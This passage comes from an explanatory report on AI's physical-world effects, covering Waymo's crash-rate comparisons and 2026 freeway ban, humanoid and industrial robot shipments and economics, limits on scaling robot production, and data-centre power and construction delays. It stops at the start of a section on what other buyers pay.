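AI seems to have contributed most clearly to Waymo's expansion into new cities. When California approved the expansion in November 2025, Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities, according to CBS News. A year later it was in 15 metropolitan areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), or 13 according to a count that *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) attributes to the company. By either count, Waymo added more cities in one year than in the previous five. Software trained in Phoenix and San Francisco probably needs much less new work in each later city. But Waymo also had more money and cars by then, and no public data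 show how much each factor contributed.

### The record over 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, that comes to about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58.

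The gain is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. In front-to-rear crashes they had 88, against 169. The driver in front often can't prevent this kind of crash. In the earlier data that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of 15 two-car front-to-rear crashes.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark themselves, in four steps:

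1. They took police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They left out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison.
3. They raised the number of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% never reach the police.
4. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

The third step, dividing by 0.68, raises the human rate by 47%. Without it, the reduction would be 74%. The adjustment is reasonable because Waymo must report every injury crash and human drivers often don't, but the 32% underreporting figure is a national estimate that may not fit each city.

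The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read the crash descriptions that companies must send to the federal safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not been a robotaxi. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, 22% met this standard, including 64 in which a Waymo had no driver. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

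| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Waymo injury crashes counted | All in which anyone reported an injury | Only those worth reporting to the police |
| Human injury crashes counted | Police reports, adjusted for location and missing reports | Police reports without those adjustments |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
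| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two reductions are close even though the rates behind them differ by a factor of more than two. Comparing Waymo's broad count of its own crashes with the lower human rate is unfair to Waymo, but it still gives a 55% reduction. The conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets therefore does not depend on the choice of benchmark, though the exact percentage does.

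Some doubts apply to both analyses. Both depend on mileage figures from Waymo, which no American rule requires companies to publish. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymos in reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes also happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. If Waymo drives more on slow streets, its record would look better as a result, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to check this. The reduction in reportable crashes also varied by city. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 3% higher than the human one.

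Waymo's cars are newer than average, but insurance data suggest this explains little of their safety advantage. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

### The freeway suspension

Most of the setbacks in 2026 involved freeways, which these safety figures exclude. In May, several Waymos drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and the company stopped using freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Some had driven past signs closing the ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July with new software meant to recognise construction zones and choose better routes (KPRC AM 950, 2026, *Waymo Resumes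 Freeway Operations After Software Fix*).

The problem recurred, and Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, when Waymos entered a construction closure. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) places that closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or injury. On November 10 another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The next day the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on November 17. It applied only in California, despite the Technopolis News headline, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

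Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, both apparently covering its whole fleet. One concerns the closed lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished updating the software for this second fault on November 6. As of November 30, its only remedy for the closed-lane fault was to keep the cars off freeways. California's bar will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

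Waymo has also had trouble with school buses. In November the federal regulator began to examine whether an update had stopped its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said every car had the update by November 17, 2025, and most of the reported incidents happened after that date. A company can send new software to thousands of cars much faster than it could retrain thousands of drivers. Finding out whether the software works takes much longer than sending it, because the cars have to meet the rare situation again.

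Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still be banned. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash statistics, but people working behind the cones rely on cars staying out. When the same fault recurs, regulators also have reason to act before anyone is injured.

Changes outside the car may help. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials send companies the boundaries of a temporary zone that their cars must leave or avoid. Road crews could report closed lanes in a similar way, though this would work only if they reported each closure promptly and correctly.

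### How far the case carries over

Waymo took about eleven years to go from the start of the project to public service, but this is a poor guide to how long other machines will take, because driving had several advantages. Roads and car factories already existed. The software has to control little more than steering and speed, and nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash. A robot that repaired buildings would need many separate skills, and its developer would have to prove each one reliable.

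Robotaxis are also easier to expand because the car industry already exists, and few other robots have a manufacturing base that large. Roughly 600,000 robotaxis, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would cover 1% of the miles driven in America. That is more than 130 times Waymo's fleet, but only about 4% of the new cars and light trucks that Americans buy in a year. Sensors, depots and permits might still hold growth back.

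Mistakes on public roads can injure or kill people and end a company's driverless programme. Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise lost its California permits and later closed. Robots fenced off from people can fail many times without hurting anyone, so their developers can put them to work much earlier and learn from the failures.

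The starting date matters too. Google began three years before neural networks transformed image recognition, and a company starting today can use far better software. Competitors could show how much time this saves, but their safety is hard to compare. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, and Baidu and other Chinese companies run driverless services in several cities. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any company other than Waymo because the others publish little or no mileage. No public analysis of comparable quality seems to exist for Tesla or the Chinese operators.

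## Robots at work and the limits on making more

Unlike robotaxis, most robots come from small industries, so a shortage of machines could limit AI's physical effects even after the machines become skilled.

### Five million industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts industrial robots, which are reprogrammable factory manipulators with three or more axes. IFR (2026) reports that a record 5 million were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, exceeding the IFR's forecast of 575,000. The number installed and the growth in the total imply that about 190,000 older robots went out of service. At 9% growth a year, the number in operation would double about every eight years.

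Most of the automation in these totals involves no AI, because conventional arms repeat programmed paths. Annual installations doubled in the ten years to 2024, before robot foundation models were in regular use. South Korea has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with a world average of 152. If every country matched South Korea's ratio, factories would have about 35 million robots without any advance in AI.

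Nobody seems to publish a count of robots under learned control. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) puts greater autonomy through AI first on the International Federation of Robotics' list, and describes such robots as becoming more common. They are hard to count because a robot's control can be partly learned. For example, a neural network may find a part in a camera image, and a fixed program may then direct the robot to pick it up.

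### How many humanoids there are

Humanoids are the robots most closely associated with AI, and estimates of their number vary. Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped that year. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000.

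The estimates for the first half of 2026 are further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three. The highest is from a Chinese industry alliance, even though that estimate covers only Chinese makers.

| Period | Humanoids | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 13,000 | Omdia |
| 2025 | About 16,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| First half of 2026 | 19,100 | Smart Analytics Global |
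| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| First half of 2026 | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance |
| First nine months of 2026 | Over 38,000 | Counterpoint Research |

Part of the variation may come from definitions. Some firms count robots when they leave the factory and others when a customer installs them, and firms may differ on whether a robot with two arms on a wheeled base is a humanoid. But their counts also differ for the same companies. TechNode (2026), which gives the total of 19,100, lists 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, the two largest makers. Counterpoint lists about 9,700 and 7,000. These two makers account for about 2,400 of the 2,900-robot gap between the totals, so small makers that one firm missed cannot explain most of it.

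The safest way to judge growth is to follow one firm's figures over time, and Counterpoint has the longest public series. It counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial report published on December 4. Adding the 16,000 from 2025 gives about 54,000 in 21 months, or about 1% of the number of industrial robots in operation.

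### Who buys humanoids

Most buyers use humanoid robots for something other than factory or warehouse work. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that entertainment, data collection, research and education accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Guiding visitors and serving shoppers accounted for about 19%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. At 2025's pace, factories would have installed about 300,000 conventional industrial robots in the same six months. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

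Other estimates are very different. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, though "commercial" may include paid performances and shop guides. An HSBC analyst expects factories to account for about half of Chinese demand in 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Counterpoint's breakdown seems more credible because it names the uses separately and roughly agrees with another research firm, IDC (2026), which found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

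Company accounts show a similar pattern. *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, reports that Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 and earned 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months from research and education, against 9% from industrial and other business uses. According to Nexithon Technologies, the head of LinkerBot, another Chinese robotics company, estimated that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working.

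Today's sales of humanoids are a poor measure of how much physical work they do, because the sales include robots bought for research and data collection. Those robots may matter later, because their recordings can train better models.

### What Agility's accounts show

Agility Robotics, an American company, has one of the longest commercial records in the field. Its robot Digit walks on birdlike legs and carries plastic boxes, called totes, around warehouses. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Digit's hands as more like grippers or claws. The company had to publish its accounts before it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026.

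Agility Robotics had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Nearly two thirds of the sales were to parties with ties to the company. One of Agility's investors bought five robots for $210,000 each, more than half the year's sales, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's close reading of the company's filing.

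Agility's revenue fell to $174,362 in the first half of 2026, and the company sold no robots. It plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month. At that price, renting out three or four robots for six months would bring in about as much revenue.

Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours and nine customer sites, but the robots have not yet started work at some of them. No public document seems to give the total number of robots in service. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility's October slides list three at a warehouse run by the logistics firm GXO and eight at the parts maker Schaeffler, though Schaeffler has confirmed only three. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) cites an outside estimate that dozens of Agility's Digit robots are in pilots or paid work. This is weak evidence, but if 50 robots had shared the 65,000 hours equally, each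 would have worked 1,300 hours, or between seven and eight months of single shifts.

The best evidence of robots doing useful work comes from the GXO warehouse in Georgia, where Digits moved their first 100,000 totes in about 17 months. 钛媒体 compares that rate, around 200 a day, to what one human worker moves in a single shift. Neither company has published how many totes a robot moves per hour, so the total could be low because the robots were slow, worked short hours or had few totes to move.

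GXO has run 45 humanoid pilots with several suppliers. It said in August that none of its humanoids had gone into production in 2026 and that it had not yet earned a return on them. It has since agreed to use Digit robots at two more warehouses. GXO is probably paying to learn how to use humanoids before they become cheaper, which is a sensible reason to buy a few but a weaker reason to buy thousands.

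### When a rented robot is worth its price

Because the rent is fixed, a robot costs less per hour the more hours it works. Sankar puts the full cost of a warehouse worker at about $24–28 an hour. A Digit that works one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour, and it matches the worker's cost at roughly 330 hours a month, or two shifts.

This comparison assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. At half that pace, it would have to work about 660 of the 730 hours in a month to match the cost of a worker at this rent. Digit 5 will work for 90 minutes and then charge for nine, so 660 hours is close to the most it could work even if it never broke down or ran out of totes. At a third of a person's pace, it could not match that cost.

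Safety rules also restrict where robots can work. In 2023 Amazon tested two of Agility's Digit robots in a warehouse near Seattle, but kept them in an area separate from its staff. When Agility proposed expanding the trial, Amazon said that certifying one of its own wheeled robots had taken three or four years, and asked how a robot that has to balance could pass. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm or cart safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall over. Agility has designed Digit 5 to work near people, but does not expect general sales to begin until late 2027.

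Agility also has over $300 million in orders for Digit 5, all from one customer with ties to the company. The customer would rent 1,000 robots for three years if they meet agreed targets, and would receive rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go to work. This is much weaker evidence of demand than 1,000 unconditional sales would be.

Agility's plan depends heavily on making robots more cheaply. It expects the parts for each Digit 5 to cost $150,000 at launch, $75,000 when it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000 a year. Between the last two targets, the cost would have to fall by about 24% each time annual output doubled. The company had built about ten by November 2026, and aims to have about 800 in use in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030.

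### How quickly production is growing

If a robot clearly worth its price appeared, manufacturers would still have to build it in large numbers. Denain and Rivière examine how quickly they could do so, starting from recent growth in five kinds of robot.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
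| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Mature types of robot are growing slowly, while those that started from almost nothing are growing fastest. Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year, a figure Denain and Rivière treat as highly speculative. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable because buyers use them for inspection and security.

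Humanoid shipments in 2026 are close to the trend, but their growth may be slowing. A doubling time of six months would quadruple annual shipments to about 64,000. Makers had shipped 38,000 by the end of September, so they would need to ship another 26,000 in the last quarter to reach that total. If they only match the third quarter's 16,000, the year's total will be about 54,000, implying a doubling time of just under seven months.

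The slowdown is clearer in the half-year figures. Counterpoint's growth rates imply shipments of about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2025, 10,500 in the second half and 22,000 in the first half of 2026, roughly doubling every six months. Shipments of 32,000 in the second half of 2026 would be only 45% higher than in the first. One quarter is too little to establish a new trend, and companies often ship more at the end of the year.

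### What happened when demand jumped

Past surges in demand give a rough idea of how much production can accelerate. Denain and Rivière compare the yearly growth in output of several products before and after a war suddenly increased demand for them. In the table, a growth factor of 1.25 means output rose by 25% a year.

| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
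| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The study takes a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases and multiplies a robot type's present growth factor by these numbers. Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, an annual growth factor of about 2.3. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 3.2, and by 2.2 gives about 5, so the doubling time would fall to between five and seven months (the study gives five to eight).

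In the study's scenario for humanoid robots, growth slows to a doubling every nine months, which brings output to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Demand then jumps, and three years of wartime-style growth would raise output to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The method is simple, and the historical cases could mislead in either direction. In the 1940s governments ordered car factories to make tanks and aircraft, and they might not do the same for robots. But a machine that could do most manual work would probably be worth more to its buyers than any product in the table, giving companies more money and stronger reasons to remove each bottleneck. Still, even with government money and wartime urgency, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build.

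### How long a factory takes

Spending more can shorten the time it takes to open a new factory, but can't eliminate it. Workers have to put up the building, install and test precision machines, and then learn to run the line. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that 6–9 months is realistic in China with unlimited money, although 10–12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

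In the West, converting an existing car plant can be much faster than building a new one. Ford converted a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric cars in 8–10 months. Conversion saves little time in China, where building a new factory takes about as long.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate starts from Agility's factory in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could reach 60% of that target. It currently makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on a large increase in production. But the assumed output per square foot is close to that of car factories, which makes it plausible for a mature industry.

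The staffing estimate is less certain. Based on battery and car plants, the study suggests that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run these factories. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its factory, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but staffing would have to fall by more than 80% to reach even the top of the study's range. Even 800,000 would be a small share of China's factory workforce, so hiring looks like less of an obstacle than building the factories and supplying them with parts.

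### Reducers and the other parts in short supply

An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force, while a robot's knee needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, for example, it would convert 3,000 revolutions a minute at 0.5 newton-metres into 30 revolutions a minute at 50 newton-metres, ignoring friction. A humanoid robot usually has 20 to 40 reducers.

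To find the limit set by each part, Denain and Rivière divide the world's present output by the number each robot needs:

largest possible robot output = parts made per year ÷ parts per robot

Planetary reducers suit load-bearing joints such as the hip, and factories make about 3 million of them a year. The study's humanoid uses six, so that output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. It also uses four cycloidal reducers, a type often used in elbows, and world output of 2 million a year would also be enough for 500,000. Because each robot needs both types, doubling the output of only one would leave the limit at 500,000.

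| Part | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

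The supply of cameras, batteries and bearings is far from limiting robot production. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make.

These limits leave out demand from other buyers of the parts. Industrial arms also use reducers, and if each of the 600,000 arms installed in 2025 had six, they would have used 3.6 million. But the figures for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because many manufacturers do not publish their output.

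The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but only about eight times the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Shipments would reach it in early 2028 if they kept doubling every six months, or in late 2028 if they doubled every nine months.

Manufacturers are unlikely to wait until then to expand. Making reducers requires accuracy to within micrometres, but not the far finer precision or the clean rooms that computer chips need. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

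But other parts would soon run short as well, and the industries that make them would all have to expand together. Building ten million humanoids a year would take 20 times the present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, 10 times that of strain wave reducers, 8 times that of torque sensors and encoders, and more than twice that of servo motors.

Complicated hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied the design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Robots for warehouses and light manufacturing can probably do without such hands, since robots with simple grippers have already learned a surprising range of tasks.

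### How many robots by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the delays for factories and parts to estimate the yearly rate of robot production at the end of 2030, not the total number of robots in use. They again assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, leaving about two years of fast growth.

| Robot type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck |
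|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison because they account for the shortage of parts. All the estimates are rough, since nobody has tried to expand this industry so quickly.

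Even robot production in the plausible range would replace only a small part of the world's physical work at first. Suppose that factories made 10 million robots a year and each robot worked 20 hours a day at a person's pace. Each year's robots would do the work of about 35 million people on 40-hour weeks. If two billion people do physical work, that is less than 2% of the total.

The study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. It leaves out robots building robots and much more capable AI directing the work. Either could speed up growth, though the study predicts that robots will help substantially only after companies have deployed large numbers of them.

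The study's assumption about demand is more optimistic. It assumes that humanoids, or wheeled robots with arms, can do most manual tasks and that buyers have almost unlimited money. Nothing in the 2026 sales figures suggests that this has begun. Companies can already make more humanoids than they can put to productive use, so for now the robots' limited usefulness is a tighter constraint than the supply of reducers.

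### China's share of supply

These limits vary greatly by country. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode. Fortune (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 85% for 2025, when the American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer. China also installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total (IFR, 2026).

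Price is part of the reason. Unitree's humanoid revenue in 2025 averaged about $25,000 per robot, an eighth of the $200,000 that Agility plans to charge for a Digit 5. The two are not equivalent, because most of Unitree's sales are of a smaller robot popular with researchers. For four-legged robots, Chinese makers have brought prices more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

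In China, reducer makers, robot makers and customers are also often in the same industrial districts, so they can test and change a part quickly. Denain and Rivière expect Chinese reducer makers, which accept lower profits, to expand faster than the established Japanese ones.

Agility buys about 75% of Digit's nearly 6,000 parts from American suppliers, which protects it from trade disputes but probably raises its costs. If Western governments restricted Chinese robots and parts, their own manufacturers would have to make more reducers as well as build factories. The study's estimates for 2030 cover the whole world, and the West would probably take longer to reach the same growth if it supplied itself.

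## Data centres, chips and electricity supply

AI runs in data centres, which need chips, cooling and a lot of electricity. AI companies' orders are already large enough to lengthen the wait for gas turbines and raise the price of phones. This is the demand route, in which AI changes infrastructure through spending.

### One data centre from order to operation

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is a typical large project. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the site at 875 acres and the cost at $32 billion, including the computers. The developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power two years after construction began.

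A developer first looks for land where power is easy to get. Distance from users hardly matters, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to go from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. The developer also needs permits for buildings, water supply and emissions from any generators. An American site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major air permit. A gigawatt of diesel generators could exceed that limit within hours, so companies mostly keep diesel for backup.

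A data centre developer asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the load, plans upgrades, orders equipment, gets its own approvals, and builds lines and a substation. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that this process takes four years on average in the United States, up from 12–18 months in 2022. A 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, takes seven years.

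Some of that time is spent waiting for transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. A developer who wants to generate power on site has to wait for turbines instead. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the IEA, say delivery could take around five years. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reports a wait of three years or more at one large manufacturer.

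Construction is quicker. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. A cabinet of 72 AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries it to a water circuit, and chillers release it outdoors. Finally, technicians install, connect and test the computers. In its construction timelines, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if power or cooling equipment is missing.

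| Step | Usual duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years, depending on the site | No standard figure |
| **Grid connection (slowest)** | **4 years on average in the US, 7 in Northern Virginia** | Lovely |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years | Lovely |
| Gas turbines, for on-site power | 3–5 years | Penrod; Spencer and Singh |
| Building shell | 18–24 months | Lovely |
| Cooling, chips, networking and commissioning | About 5 months after the roof | Epoch AI |

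These steps overlap, so the total depends on the longest of them:

time to operation = the longer of (power supply) and (building + fitting out)

The site waits 48 months for power. Building the shell takes 21 months and fitting it out takes 5, and both happen during that wait, so the site opens after 48 months. It would open no sooner if robots and better software halved the construction time.

Some projects are much faster. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, in an existing factory building. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the giant sites that Epoch AI tracks. But those times are measured from when workers clear the land, so they leave out any earlier wait for power.

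Abilene avoided part of the wait by starting with gas turbines on site and connecting to the grid later. However, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. A 1.2-gigawatt campus would therefore need about 1.6 to 2 gigawatts of generators. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of American projects relying on their own gas plants have begun clearing land or building.

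### How much electricity and money

If Abilene drew its full 1.2 gigawatts all year, it would use

1.2 GW × 8,760 hours = 10,512 gigawatt-hours

or about 10.5 terawatt-hours (TWh). At an average of 80% of full power, an assumed figure, it would use 8.4 TWh, slightly less than the city of Seattle.

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of all electricity use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

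Data centres account for less of the recent growth in electricity consumption than their prominence suggests. World consumption rose by 3% in 2025, or roughly 830 TWh, and data centres added about 70 TWh of that. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth.

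The effect is much larger in the United States. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* (2026) cites an IEA forecast that data centres will cause half the growth in American electricity demand between 2026 and 2030. The US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, a range wide enough to make planning power plants difficult.

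Spending is growing faster than electricity use. Spencer and Singh report that the largest technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and plan about $715 billion for 2026, mostly on data centres. By comparison, the American energy sector invested slightly less than $600 billion in 2024. Much of the technology companies' spending is on computers. Investment in power equipment, generation and grid upgrades for data centres was a little over $100 billion worldwide in 2025, according to GreentechLead's *Global Energy Investment to Reach $3.4 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

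### Orders, queues and delays

Gas turbine orders at GE Vernova have built up quickly. The company says its orders and reservations rose from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that they reached 116 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, and that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (November 2026) says the company expects at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year. Siemens Energy has a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts.

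AI accounts for only part of the demand for gas turbines. Data centre operators make up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers. Utilities also buy turbines to supply data centres, so AI's share of orders could be higher, but the customer list doesn't show by how much.

Queues for grid connections are a poor guide to what people will build. Requests from large electricity users in Texas, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, and Lovely gives about 410 for April. Record demand on the Texas grid is 85 gigawatts. A developer can ask for power at several sites and build at one, or ask before finding any customers. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, even if they used less. Its queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

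Power plants also wait for grid connections. At the end of 2025, American generation and storage projects totalling more than 2,060 gigawatts were seeking a connection, according to Berkeley Lab. By the end of 2023, developers had built only about 14% of the capacity for which they had requested connections between 2000 and 2018, so most of the projects now waiting will probably never be built. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to examine their rules for connecting large electricity users, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

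Skilled labour is another limit. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year between 2024 and 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, which may be about as long as a developer waits for a power connection. Higher wages can attract electricians from other building sites sooner, but this delays work at those sites.

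Analysts disagree about how many data centre projects are late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the large data centres due in 2026 would be delayed by power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. SemiAnalysis, which studies chips and data centres, replied that almost all of these projects were speculative and nobody should have expected them in 2026. Sightline's figures partly support this reply, since only 5 of the 16 gigawatts planned for the year were under construction.

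Construction sites also face possible delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports an analysis of satellite images which suggested that about 40% of sites due in 2026 could finish more than three months late. The companies denied it. A three-month delay is much less serious than a cancellation, and nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Local opposition may have a more lasting effect. Sightline counted more than ten new moratorium proposals in American states within one month.

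### What other buyers pay

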